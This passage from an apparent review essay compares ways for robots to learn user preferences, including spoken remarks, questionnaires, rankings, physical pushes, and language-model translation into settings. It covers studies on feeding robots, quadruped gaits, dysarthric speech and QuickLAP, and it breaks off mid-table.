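Active learning, which the study didn't test, could shorten this further. *Asking Smarter Questions* improved a robot's reward function with ten comparisons. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), people walked on a treadmill with a motorised hip brace and made 12 comparisons to show which pattern of assistance they preferred. The researchers chose that number after a pilot study, to avoid tiring people or making them forget the options. Twelve comparisons in the kitchen study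 would have taken just under nine minutes, about two and a half minutes longer than the remarks.

Remarks would probably still have been quicker, because they covered the whole task. The questionnaire asked about seven situations, and a separate knockout for each would take almost an hour and a half. An active method would need to apply what it learned in one situation to the next. The study therefore supports remarks over exhaustive comparisons, but remarks would probably save only minutes over a well-designed set of comparisons.

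A robot can also save the user effort by asking only when it needs to. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule requires someone to decide how much of a burden a question is to the user. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, measured that burden for a robot that picks up food with a fork. In an online study, people answered the robot's questions while doing sums, transcribing a video or doing nothing else, and rated the workload after every question.

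The average workload, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 for a group of 14 people with limited mobility and three therapists who simulated a disability, and 0.36 for 89 other people. The difference is statistically significant but small, and may be partly due to the wording of one rating that made up 40 per cent of the score. The first group rated mental or physical demand, while the second rated only mental demand.

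Banerjee and colleagues used these ratings to predict the workload of each new question. Their robot asks for help only if the risk of choosing the wrong way to pick up the food outweighs that workload. In a test with 19 people, it succeeded 26 per cent more often than a robot that never asked, and it raised workload 47 per cent less than one that always asked. Only one of the 19, a person with multiple sclerosis, had a mobility limitation. This person rated the workload as low with every method, perhaps because the questions were simple or because the participant often asks for help in daily life.

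### The case for a questionnaire

Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire was easy to use, but argue that researchers have to rewrite it for every new ability or situation. This is less of a drawback than it seems, because a language model could draft the questions from a list of settings and permitted values. Engineers have to write that list for Shankar and colleagues' own method too, since each decision tree controls one setting and has to end in an instruction the robot can follow.

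The bigger problem is how long they take to answer. If participants chose all three settings in all seven situations, they gave 21 answers at about 12 seconds each. At that rate, a robot with ten settings and 20 situations would need 200 answers, or 40 minutes. A better form could ask for one default per setting and then for exceptions, but users would still have to read many options that don't matter to them, whereas with remarks they can mention just what they care about.

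They can also forget to mention a preference. The remarks in the study ranged from 4 to 226 words, and four words can hardly cover speed, distance and notifications across a whole task. A questionnaire includes a question about notifications, but if someone's remark doesn't mention them, it's unclear whether the person is happy with any frequency or didn't think of it.

Fixed options also limit what people can ask for. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people with limited mobility about a robot that helps with eating, drinking and wiping the mouth. They collected 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until just before it reached their head, while another had a breathing tube and needed to eat slowly. By the researchers' count, an earlier feeding robot with preset options could handle 17 of the 46 types, and their robot,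 which takes spoken or typed requests, could handle 36. Their robot had an advantage because they built it with these requests in mind.

### Changing the rules during a meal

The FEAST robot follows behaviour trees, which set out the steps of each action and the conditions for moving on. Engineers gave the steps adjustable settings with fixed limits. For example, speed can be low, medium or high, and the wait before the robot continues by itself can last from 5 to 100 seconds. A language model, GPT-4o, translates each request into changes to these settings. It can also add steps in which the robot pauses, waits for a gesture or moves back from the user.

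An ordinary program then rejects any change that falls outside the limits. This is a stricter safeguard than asking a second language model, but it can still let through a change that is permitted but wrong, as the second model can. One user asked the robot to "Use button when completing a transfer when taking a sip", but the language model applied the change to the fork and the face wipe as well as the cup.

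The user found the mistake because the robot reported what it had changed and could answer questions about its settings. After several more exchanges, the user wrote a longer request that named the right signal for each tool. Any measure of the effort a remark takes should include the time spent on such corrections. Shankar and colleagues' study couldn't include it because nobody used the resulting rules.

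Jenamani and colleagues tested the robot in the homes of two users, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, who each ate three meals with it. Average workload was 22 out of 100 for the first user and 7 for the second. The second user found it easier to convey preferences to the robot than to a human caregiver. But the ratings cover whole meals rather than the requests alone, and both users helped develop the robot and co-authored the paper. Evidence from older people is also limited. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) mentions a test of VoicePilot, a spoken interface for a feeding robot, with 11 older adults.

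At a meal with company, the user with multiple sclerosis set the robot to wait 100 seconds between bites, but found that too short and kept watching the countdown instead of following the conversation. People can state a preference clearly and still misjudge how it will work out. The user also wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges than on chicken, but the robot had only one setting for dipping depth, so the user had to give a new instruction every time the food changed. A decision tree that sets the depth according to the food on the fork would solve this.

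The same user thought that writing a full set of requests for each new situation would be an unnecessary burden. They suggested describing the occasion, letting the robot propose settings and then correcting those. This would combine the strengths of a remark and a questionnaire, since the robot would fill in the questionnaire from one sentence and the user would still see any settings they had forgotten to mention.

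### When the robot can't make out the words

Everyone in Shankar and colleagues' study could speak. A few had mild dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech caused by poor muscle control. This led to small transcription errors, which the system handled, but the researchers warn that larger errors would carry over directly into the robot's rules.

Such errors are common for people with severe dysarthria. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial systems on recordings of eight speakers. None of the systems had adapted to the speakers. For mild dysarthria, the best systems got 1 to 2 per cent of words wrong. For severe dysarthria, every system had an error rate above 51 per cent.

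A transcript with a low error rate can still lose the speaker's meaning. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word and makes no sense. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which has more errors but keeps the meaning. Dropping only the first word of "don't come closer" would give a robot the opposite instruction, with serious results. The robot could reduce this risk by repeating its new rule and waiting for the user to confirm it.

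Training speech recognisers on impaired speech makes them much more accurate. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026), which collects recordings from people with disabilities, organised a second contest for speech recognisers as part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry trained on about 950 hours of speech from over 1,100 people. It got 11.7 per cent of words wrong, compared with 21.5 per cent for the organisers' baseline. In a separate analysis of new speakers and new sentences, training cut the share of wrong characters from 52 to 31 per cent for the people who were hardest to understand. A freely worded remark with almost a third of its characters wrong may still be unusable.

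The system recognised sentences much more accurately when the speaker had already recorded them for training. For the 30 speakers with the most errors in another part of the analysis, it got 29 per cent of characters wrong in new sentences, but only 6 per cent in recorded ones. Nguyen and colleagues caution that this exaggerates the difference, because they picked the speakers by the system's errors. Still, it suggests that a user with severe dysarthria could record a few answers, such as "slower", "farther away" and "that's fine", and use them to fill in a spoken questionnaire. This wouldn't work for free remarks, because their wording isn't known in advance.

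Some people can't speak at all and type by looking at letters on a screen. According to *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, this usually produces fewer than ten words per minute. The average remark in the kitchen study had 73 words, which takes about half a minute to say but more than seven minutes to type with the eyes. Giving the remarks would take about 13 minutes in total instead of six, slightly longer than the knockout of 17 comparisons. The longest remark would take over 22 minutes to type. Language models can speed up eye typing by suggesting words, but a questionnaire needs only one selection per answer and may be the better choice for these users.

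## Describing a gait, then ranking a few examples

The decision trees in Shankar and colleagues' study could end in an instruction such as "move at low speed" without specifying the speed. Few people could give a number before seeing the robot move at several speeds. A style of movement is even harder to describe exactly. Someone may want a four-legged robot to walk "happily" towards a child. Most ways of walking don't fit that word, but many do, and people who don't study robots have no names for the differences between them.

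*Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) combines a description with a short ranking. The user asks for a happy walk, a large language model proposes four, and the user ranks them. A program then uses the ranking to work out a walk that may differ from all four.

### Five numbers for a walk

The robot, a small four-legged machine called Pupper, has three joints in each leg. Nobody could state a preference for 12 joints at every moment, so the researchers reduced a walk to a setting of five numbers:

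| Number | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Speed | How fast the robot moves |
| Pitch | How far the body tilts, nose up or nose down |
| Trot (1 or 0) | Diagonal pairs of legs move together |
| Pace (1 or 0) | The two legs on the same side move together |
| Bound (1 or 0) | The front legs move together, then the back legs |

A hypothetical setting of (0.3, 0.1, 1, 0, 0) would be a slow trot with a slight tilt. Each of the last three numbers switches a gait on or off, and only one can be on. If the program computes fractions for these numbers, it turns on the gait with the largest fraction.

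In the methods that train a reward network, the robot has to practise again whenever the reward changes. Clark and colleagues avoid this by training a single policy that takes the five numbers as an input. They drew the numbers at random throughout training in simulation, and the reward measured how closely the robot matched them. One term of the reward depends on the squared difference between the requested pitch and the actual one. This training is done only once, during set-up. The robot can then walk according to any setting in the range used in training, so a new user only has to change the policy's input.

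The small setting is also why a few answers can help a lot. It has only five numbers to adjust, whereas few-shot preference learning, which Hejna and Sadigh developed for reward networks, still has to adjust many thousands for a new task.

### Where the four walks come from

The language model, GPT-4, receives examples in which an expert has paired a description of a walk with its five numbers, then produces numbers for the user's description. In this technique, called language-to-reward prompting, the model fills in a reward formula and the trained policy controls the legs. The simplest version uses the model's answer unchanged, but Clark and colleagues ask for several deliberately varied answers. For "happy", GPT-4 proposes trots and bounds at different speeds and tilts.

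The proposals need to be good because a ranking can only place the preferred walk relative to the ones the person has seen. Suppose four walks differ only in speed, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres per second, and people like a walk less the further its speed is from their ideal. Someone ranks them 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2. Their ideal must be below 0.7, the midpoint of 0.6 and 0.8, because they prefer 0.6 to 0.8. It must also be above 0.6, the midpoint of 0.4 and 0.8, because they prefer 0.8 to 0.4. The ranking therefore puts the ideal between 0.6 and 0.7, although none of the walks had a speed between those two.

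If all four walks had been far too slow for this person, the fastest would have ranked first, and the program would have learned only that the ideal is above 0.7. Random proposals often cause this problem, because four walks cover very few of the possible combinations of speed, tilt and gait.

### Thousands of comparisons from one ranking

A ranking of four walks contains six comparisons, one for each pair. The program makes many more by cutting each recording into short overlapping pieces. It assumes that if the user prefers walk A to walk B, they also prefer any piece of A to any piece of B. With recordings of T time steps and pieces of k steps, this gives

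6 × (T − k)²

comparisons. For recordings of 100 steps and pieces of 20, that comes to 38,400. The program then adjusts the five numbers to fit these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model and the cross-entropy loss described earlier.

Ranking four walks still provides at most 4.6 bits of information, far less than a person could supply by answering 38,400 questions. The pieces only give the program more examples of how the preferred walk differs from the others. The assumption behind them is reasonable for a steady trot, which looks much the same throughout. It would fail for a walk that starts timidly and ends with a leap, and Clark and colleagues list such sequences among the things their method can't yet handle.

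### How well it worked

The researchers tested the method in simulation on five moods: happy, sad, scared, angry and excited. An expert chose a setting for each mood, and a scripted teacher ranked the proposals by how closely they matched that setting. The error is the average squared difference between the program's setting and the expert's.

Eleven people then watched videos of walks for the same five moods and rated from 1 to 7 how well each walk matched its mood. In a separate study, five people each described two behaviours of their own, such as "nervous" or "playful", ranked four walks themselves and rated the results.

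| Method | Error in simulation | Rating by 11 viewers | Rating by 5 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then ranking | 0.223 | 5.46 | 5.5 |
| Ranking of random walks | 0.455 | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| Description only | 0.821 | 4.33 | 3.9 |
| Description, then more prompting | not tested | not tested | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 ranks its own proposals | no average given | 3.90 | not tested |

The paper states that the combined method's error was 53 per cent lower than that of rankings alone and 62 per cent lower than that of language alone, but the errors it reports work out to reductions of 51 and 73 per cent, respectively. The combined method had the lowest error of the three by either set of figures.

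Language alone had by far the largest error, but people rated its walks almost as highly as those from rankings alone. How error was measured may explain this. If it is a plain average over the five numbers, choosing the wrong gait adds 0.4 by itself, because one switch is wrongly on and another wrongly off. But a viewer may not mind whether a happy robot trots or bounds.

GPT-4 could not replace the person's judgement. When it ranked its own proposals, viewers liked the result less than its single best guess. Good proposals helped only when the ranker, whether a person or a simulated stand-in, had a definite goal.

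People preferred the combined method in about 76 per cent of choices in both studies. For the five users, the figure was 76.67 per cent, which corresponds to 23 wins out of 30, since each person compared the method with three rivals on two behaviours. Each person made six of the 30 choices, so one user with different tastes could have moved the result by up to 20 percentage points. But these five people were teaching the robot something they had thought of themselves, whereas participants in the studies by Merker and colleagues and Hirota and colleagues worked mostly towards a goal the researchers had set.

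#### Why more words barely helped

The users could also watch the walk GPT-4 produced from their description and then prompt the model again. This raised the average rating only from 3.9 to 4.2, which could easily be chance with five people. In some cases the new walk was no better than the old one. Clark and colleagues suggest that describing what is wrong can be more of a burden than ranking, but the users rated the finished walks, not the effort of giving feedback.

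Shankar and colleagues found the opposite in their kitchen study, where free remarks took less effort than comparisons. The two results are compatible if the effort depends on what people have to describe. Speed, distance and notifications have everyday names. Someone who finds a walk "not playful enough" may not know whether the speed, the tilt or the gait is the cause, but can still recognise a more playful walk.

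Rankings may have been at a disadvantage in these tests, just as comparisons were in Hirota and colleagues' study. The rankings-only method chose walks at random, and the researchers didn't test a version that chose them by expected information gain. They argue that such methods need more than four examples to estimate their uncertainty. That may be true when the robot starts from nothing, but a further test could settle the question.

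#### Newer models and newer robots

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably propose better settings. That would improve the results of both language alone and the combined method, so the gap between them could narrow. But even with a better model, "playful" would still fit many walks, and the word doesn't specify which one a particular person has in mind.

More recent work on four-legged robots has developed parts of this approach but has not repeated the test with people. In *MAPL* (2026), a language model, rather than the robot's owner, ranks simulated walks on one criterion at a time. The program learns a separate reward for each criterion, then adds the rewards together. The resulting policies performed at least as well as those trained on expert-designed rewards.

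In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that accepts weights instead of a description of the gait. The three weights, which add up to one, set how much following commands accurately, keeping the body steady and saving energy each matter. They are like the careful and hurried coffee drinkers' weights, except that the robot can act on new ones immediately.

On a real robot, the Unitree Go2, raising one weight from a third to 0.8 usually had the intended effect. Favouring energy efficiency reduced the energy used per metre by 11 to 30 per cent, depending on the route and speed, and favouring steadiness reduced the largest tilt of the body by 9 to 59 per cent. But in the slow test, favouring steadiness also raised the average speed error from 0.33 to 2.2 metres per second.

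Mousa and colleagues did not let users adjust other requirements, such as posture and foot timing. With this design, the simulated robot fell in 6 per cent of difficult trials, compared with up to 21.8 per cent for alternative designs. The researchers chose all the weights, so users still need a way to express the weights they want. They could do this by describing a gait and then ranking a few examples.

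### How much is "slower"?

Ranking examples takes time that people don't always have. When a robot is already washing someone's arm and the person says "slower", it needs a number at once. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a system called BRIDGE for such moments. A language model, GPT-4.1, translates each remark into a change of position, speed or force:

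- "Slower" halves the speed, and "faster" doubles it.
- "Slightly" and "much" make the change smaller or larger, by an amount the model infers from examples.
- No remark can change anything by more than a factor of three, and the robot's hand never moves faster than 10 centimetres per second.

A remark can also apply to one part of the body. If someone says "press harder near my wrist", the effect fades with distance d from the wrist:

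factor = 1 + (k − 1) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here k is the factor by which the force changes at the wrist, and σ is 7 centimetres. With k = 2, the robot doubles its force at the wrist, multiplies it by 1.61 at 7 centimetres away, and multiplies it by 1.14 at 14 centimetres away.

Wang and colleagues chose a factor of two because people could notice the change, not because they had measured what people mean by "slower". The robot's quick response partly makes up for this, since it resumed moving an average of 1.7 seconds after a remark and the user could soon correct it. It also confirmed each change aloud, or asked a question if the remark was unclear, as 17 per cent were.

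Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 tried the system while a robot scratched their arm, fed them apple sauce and wiped their forearm with a dry cloth. They guided the scratching tool to a marked spot and made the deliberately slow feeding motion three to four times faster. They did this equally well without the robot's spoken replies, but found the robot more responsive and its changes easier to recognise when it replied.

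#### Believing in a change that didn't happen

The study included a condition in which the robot listened, paused and then carried on as before. Participants noticed this when the tool failed to reach the marked spot. But when they had asked for a different force in the wiping task, most rated the attempt a success, and their ratings didn't differ significantly from those for the working system. Some reported feeling a change in force that had not occurred.

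This weakens any evidence based on users' satisfaction after a remark, because people who have just asked for "a bit softer" may feel that they got it, whatever the robot did. Studies of degree therefore need to record what the robot changed as well as how people rated it, and ideally include a condition like this one. For the same reason, a robot's spoken confirmation is useful only if it is true.

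### A scale with a name at each end

A fixed factor works for speed or force because engineers can measure them. How tightly a robot folds a T-shirt is harder to express as one number. In *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), the robot learns its own scale from demonstrations. A neural network, the encoder, turns each recorded movement into a single number, z, which the policy takes as an input.

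Nothing so far would stop the encoder from placing two similar folds far apart. The researchers therefore add a penalty for every pair of demonstrations:

(|zᵢ − zⱼ| − β × dᵢⱼ)²

Here dᵢⱼ measures how much the two movements differ, and β converts that difference into units of z. The penalty is zero when distance on the scale is proportional to difference in movement. After training, a step of 0.1 should change the fold by about the same amount anywhere on the scale.

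People only have to label the two ends of the range of z, for example as the loosest and the tightest fold. A language model, GPT-4o mini, uses these labels, the current value of z and the user's remark to choose a new value. Its instructions define "slightly more" as a step of about 10 to 20 per cent of the range and "much more" as a step of 30 to 40 per cent.

The researchers compared TacStyle with policies that take the sentence itself as an input. These policies did about as well as TacStyle when every training movement had a label describing its style. When only the movements at the two extremes had labels, they did much worse, even though TacStyle had no more labels than they did.

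The difference was clearest with relative requests. The researchers started a real robot arm at the tightest fold and repeated "fold a bit more loosely than before" five times. TacStyle loosened the fold step by step. The policies that took the sentence directly as input soon settled on one tightness, and on a similar one when the request was for a tighter fold. Their language component had turned the opposite requests into nearly identical lists of numbers.

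A language model with extra knowledge of the task wrote the requests in place of real users, and the robot came closer to the target when it interpreted "slightly" much as that model did. A person might mean half or twice as much by the word. The scale also reflects differences in the recorded movements, which may not match the differences people notice. For example, an extra centimetre of pressure on a cloth could be imperceptible at one end of the scale and uncomfortable at the other.

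TacStyle handles only one quality at a time, so it can't follow an instruction like "wipe firmly but slowly." A longer scale could cover more styles, but the user and the researchers still have to understand the labels at its ends the same way.

### More of this, less of that

A robot doesn't have to interpret "slightly" if the person only says which way to change its behavior and keeps correcting it. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) lets people adjust named qualities in this way. Someone might ask a two-legged household robot to walk more softly and take smaller steps when others are asleep.

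Engineers first rank about 200 recorded clips for each quality, for example from the softest step to the hardest. One network learns to score how strongly a movement shows the quality, and another learns to reward movements that match a target score. The user watches a movement and asks for more or less of the quality, and the program looks for the right target by binary search, halving the remaining range after each answer. Finding one of ten levels takes three or four answers, and a single answer can adjust several qualities.

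The tests used four simulated tasks with 20 randomly chosen targets each. In successful trials, the walking robot reached its target after about four to five rounds of feedback, depending on the version of the method, versus 85 comparisons. A car changing lanes needed three to seven rounds, versus 162 comparisons. These tests were more favorable to comparisons than Clark and colleagues' study was, because the researchers tried several ways of choosing the comparisons and reported the best.

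Binary search treats corrections differently from a fixed step. Suppose a robot's speed starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the user says "slower", "slower" and then "faster":

| Rule | After "slower" | After "slower" again | After "faster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve or double the speed | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Move by 15% of the range | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| Binary search | 25 | 12.5 | 18.75 |

The fixed rules return to a speed that the user has already rejected, unless the user adds "a little" or the language model takes the earlier remark into account. Binary search moves to a new speed between the last two, but it assumes that the user never makes a mistake or changes their mind. If they say "slower" by accident, the remaining range may not include the right speed.

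The method was least reliable near the ends of its scales. In one trial, the program slightly raised the target for step size, but the robot's steps didn't get longer and the search stalled. Guan and colleagues traced such failures mainly to the reward network, which has to cover every possible combination of targets. Their other version has no scale and learns to make the smallest noticeable change to the current movement. It succeeded less often and sometimes repeated the movement unchanged.

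The targets were random points rather than anyone's preferences, so the tests measured how quickly directions can lead to a known goal. A person still working out what they like may go back and forth more often. The user also has to choose from qualities that engineers have prepared, while a push on the robot can show an amount that there is no word for.

### Does the robot obey the wording?

In most of these systems, a language model turns the remark into a number before the robot moves. Vision-language-action models skip that step and produce the robot's movements directly from camera images and a written instruction, so in principle an owner could just add "gently" to the request. This only works if the robot responds to the meaning of the words rather than the exact wording.

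*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested two such models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5, in simulation. π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2 per cent of attempts when told to "switch on the hot plate". π0's success at placing an eggplant on a sponge fell from 69 to 8 per cent when the researchers removed the word "purple" from the instruction, even though its training had included paraphrases to make it less sensitive to wording.

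Everyday wording was also a problem. The researchers showed people videos of completed tasks and asked how they would request each task. π0 succeeded with 23 per cent of these requests, compared with 36 per cent for the standard instructions. The second figure is rough because each task had only one standard instruction.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewording the instructions made π0.5 fail more often. A simpler model called ACT was almost unaffected, even by random words or no instruction. The researchers suspect that ACT ignored the language and recognised the task from the scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports more direct evidence of this in other models, which usually carried on with the original object when the instruction named a different one.

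A robot that performs equally well with any wording may therefore be ignoring its instructions. Buyers also can't infer much from its other strengths, since *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that the models that handle visual changes best are not the ones that handle paraphrases best. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the link between language and movement. After a paraphrase, the language part of the model still contained the correct task, but the part that produces actions mishandled it.

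#### Rewriting the request

Watts and Cui's remedy rewrites people's requests and leaves the robot's model unchanged. They test many phrasings in simulation and have a language model summarise the results in 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping the word "plate" instead of "dish". Another model then rewrites each new request according to these rules. For π0.5, this raised success from 93.6 to 97.8 per cent on tasks from its final stage of training but made no difference on other tasks. For π0, it raised success with people's own requests from 23 to about 28 per cent.

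These tests measured whether the robot did the task, not how it did it. A rewriter that turns every request into a familiar form could remove the word that expresses the preference. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem on a real robot arm by having a language model write the robot's program. This approach handled varied phrasing, while π0 and π0.5 were inconsistent.

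### Building the preference into the plan

In *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether π0.5 follows a preference added to its instruction. In a teapot task where the preference concerned the path, the real robot completed the task in 81 per cent of trials but followed the preference in only 19 per cent. Someone who checked only whether the task was finished would have thought that the robot usually followed the preference.

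Their own method, ReStruct, changes a trained robot's plan without retraining its controller. It needs a policy in the form of a state machine, a map of the phases of a task, such as reaching and grasping, and of the permitted steps between them. Suppose the user says "pick up the red cube first":

1. A vision-language model checks whether the map distinguishes the cubes. If it has only one step called "pick", the model splits it into "pick red" and "pick blue".
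2. The model translates the remark into a logical formula, and a standard program turns that into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether the robot has kept to the preference so far.
3. The program combines the automaton with the map, which removes every route that starts with the blue cube.
4. It replays recorded demonstrations through the new map, discards those that break the rule and uses the rest to guide the controller.

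The last step is necessary because a logical plan can be physically impossible. A robot that usually drops cans into a bin may grip them from above. If the user asks it to put a can on a shelf, the same grip makes the hand hit the shelf above. Replaying the demonstrations leaves the controller with grips that suit the new destination. Without this step, success at stacking cubes in the preferred way fell from 98 to 14 per cent in simulation.

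ReStruct completed the task in the preferred way in 70.9 per cent of trials in simulation and 92.5 per cent on a real robot. In the teapot task, it did so in all 32 trials. It can combine familiar actions in new ways, such as putting a red can in a blue bowl, but it can't produce an action that no demonstration contains. It also depends on the vision-language model writing the correct formula, because the robot would follow a wrong one just as strictly.

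The researchers wrote the preferences for these tests, and all of them concern objects, their order or the path. An automaton can enforce such rules because a movement either follows them or doesn't. A request like "a little slower" has no exact cutoff, so it would still need a scale like those above and a user who can correct the result.

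## Combining a remark with a push or a turn of the wheel

A push on a robot's arm shows how much to change, which a remark such as "a little slower" leaves unclear. But a push usually changes several things at once and doesn't show which of them the person wanted to change. A remark made at the same time could make that clear.

### Learning from a push

Robots that work close to people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again next time. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a push is useful information about how the robot should do its task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give a fuller account of the method:

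1. The robot plans the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes, the program bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push. The two ends stay fixed, and the bend spreads smoothly over the points in between.
3. The program treats the bent trajectory as the one the person wanted and compares its feature values with those of the planned one.
4. It adjusts the weights and plans again while the arm is still moving.

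The adjustment is:

new w = old w + α × Δφ, where Δφ = φ(bent) − φ(planned)

If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot increases the weight on closeness to the table, and α sets by how much. A push is therefore like a comparison in which the person produces the better option. Because the robot learns a weight and not just a new path, one push can also change other parts of the movement. For example, an arm pushed away from one obstacle will also keep further from the next one.

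Ten people tested this on a real arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing than with an arm that gave way but didn't learn. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the other's at 1.7. But they didn't find the learning arm more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

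### One push, several changes

People who push a cup down towards a table often tilt it by accident, and the rule above also learns from the tilt. The same problem occurs in cars, where a driver who steers away from a traffic cone also leaves the middle of the lane. Suppose the turn raises the score for distance from the cone by 0.5 and lowers the score for lane position by 0.4. With α = 1, the car correctly adds 0.5 to the cone weight but also subtracts 0.4 from the lane weight, so it may later drift off-centre on an empty road.

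Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that changed most. In a simulation where the person kept pulling the cup towards their own body by mistake, this reduced the average number of moments that needed a correction from 5.2 to 3.6. Twelve people then taught a real arm. The new rule learned the weights more accurately than the original rule when both the angle and the height of the cup were wrong, but it learned the height less accurately when only the height was wrong. The new rule did not significantly change how hard or how long people pushed.

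The rule can also pick the wrong feature. If the turn had changed the lane score by 0.6, the car would have learned only the lesson the driver didn't intend. The size of a change is weak evidence of what someone meant, and a remark like "stay away from the cone" is much better.

### Two questions for a language model

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of feedback. The person corrects the robot and says why, and the program sends GPT-4o two questions about the remark.

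The model is first asked which features the remark concerns. It answers 1 or 0 for each, and its instructions state that a feature may be irrelevant even if it changed a lot. It is then asked how far each feature's weight should move and how confident it is, from 0 to 1. If a driver shouts "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, the model might mark both as relevant and suggest small shifts with moderate confidence. "Stay away from cones" should produce a larger and more confident shift for the cone alone.

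Both prompts also list how the correction changed every feature. The model therefore reads the remark alongside a description of what the driver did.

### How the update weighs them

Take a single feature, and let x be the change in its weight. The program looks for the most probable x, given the correction, the remark and its earlier belief. Leaving out constants, the logarithm of that probability is:

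xΔφ − Λx²/2 − (μ − x)²/(2σ²)

The term xΔφ comes from the correction and favours weights that score the person's movement above the planned one. The term with Λ is the prior, which resists any change. Λ is about 1 for features the remark concerns and about a million for the rest, so their weights hardly change. The last term comes from the remark. It pulls x towards μ, the shift the language model suggested, and pulls harder when σ² is small. The program calculates σ² from the model's confidence m, roughly as ((1 − m)/m)².

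At the most probable x, the slope of this expression is zero:

Δφ − Λx + (μ − x)/σ² = 0

Multiplying by σ² and solving for x gives the update:

x = (σ²Δφ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

For the cone, let Λ = 1, Δφ = 0.5 and μ = 2. A confident remark with σ² = 0.1 (confidence of about 76 per cent) gives (0.05 + 2)/1.1, or about 1.86, which is close to the model's value of 2. A vague remark with σ² = 10 (about 24 per cent) gives (5 + 2)/11, or about 0.64, which is close to the 0.5 that the turn of the wheel would give by itself.

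The table adds the lane, for which the model suggests no shift:

| Feedback | Change in cone weight | Change in lane weight |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of the wheel alone | +0.50 | −0.40 |
| Turn plus "Steer clear of the cone" (confident, only the cone relevant) | +1.86 | 0.00 |
| Turn plus "Be careful" (vague, both relevant) | +0.64 | −0.36 |

The specific remark removes the mistake about the lane, while the vague one leaves most of it in place.

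The program also limits the suggested shift to five times the size of Δφ, which keeps the language model from making very large changes. But the limit also means that a remark has little effect on features the physical correction barely changed. If a driver turns the wheel and adds "and go a bit slower" without braking, Δφ for speed is close to zero, so the remark can hardly change the speed weight.

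### Six remarks from a simulated user

In the first tests, a program made the corrections and supplied one of six fixed remarks. Abi Nader and colleagues scaled the learned and true weights to the same overall size and took the average squared difference between them as the error, so it depends only on how well the robot learned the relative importance of the features.

| Simulated task | Corrections alone | Corrections, limited to relevant features | QuickLAP |
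|---|---|---|---|
| Arm carrying an object past an obstacle | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| Two-lane road with a cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Two-lane road with a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three-lane road with a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four-lane road with several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The paper's summary mentions a reduction in error of over 70 per cent. This holds for the two simplest roads, but the reduction was 56 per cent for the arm, 23 per cent on the three-lane road and 35 per cent on the four-lane road. The error with the cone and puddle was very low, but it depended heavily on the wording, since the reported spread across the six remarks (0.109) is larger than the average error.

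In the middle column, the remark determines only which features to update. This helped a good deal on the simple roads but barely with the arm, where almost all the gain came from the suggested shifts.

In the driving tests, adding a remark also reduced the amount of feedback needed. The error was lower after one correction with a remark than after four corrections without one. Even "Be careful" reduced the average error on the four roads from 0.51 to 0.28, and "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17. "Be careful" doesn't name anything, but the language model's prompt showed that the driver had just moved away from a cone.

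#### Was the push necessary?

A "language only" version, which drops the correction from the update formula, did about as well as the full method, with an error of 0.043 for the arm and 0.202 on the four-lane road, so it seems people could skip the correction and just talk.

But the prompt for this version still listed the feature changes that the correction had caused, so the language model could use them when it suggested a shift. When the researchers gave the model only the words, the error was much higher than with the full method, because the model couldn't tell what "Careful!" referred to. The simulations show that a language model can combine the two kinds of feedback about as well as the formula does, but not that a remark is enough by itself. Nobody tested remarks from people who made no correction.

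### Real drivers say other things

Twelve expert users then corrected a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob they could push, pull and twist, while explaining their corrections aloud. The results resembled those from the simulations. Both versions that used language beat corrections alone, and they differed little from each other.

Fifteen non-experts used a steering wheel and pedals to correct a simulated car. They first watched the driving style they were supposed to teach, then worked with each method on a different road. Abi Nader and colleagues report these averages:

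| Result | Corrections alone | "Language only" | QuickLAP |
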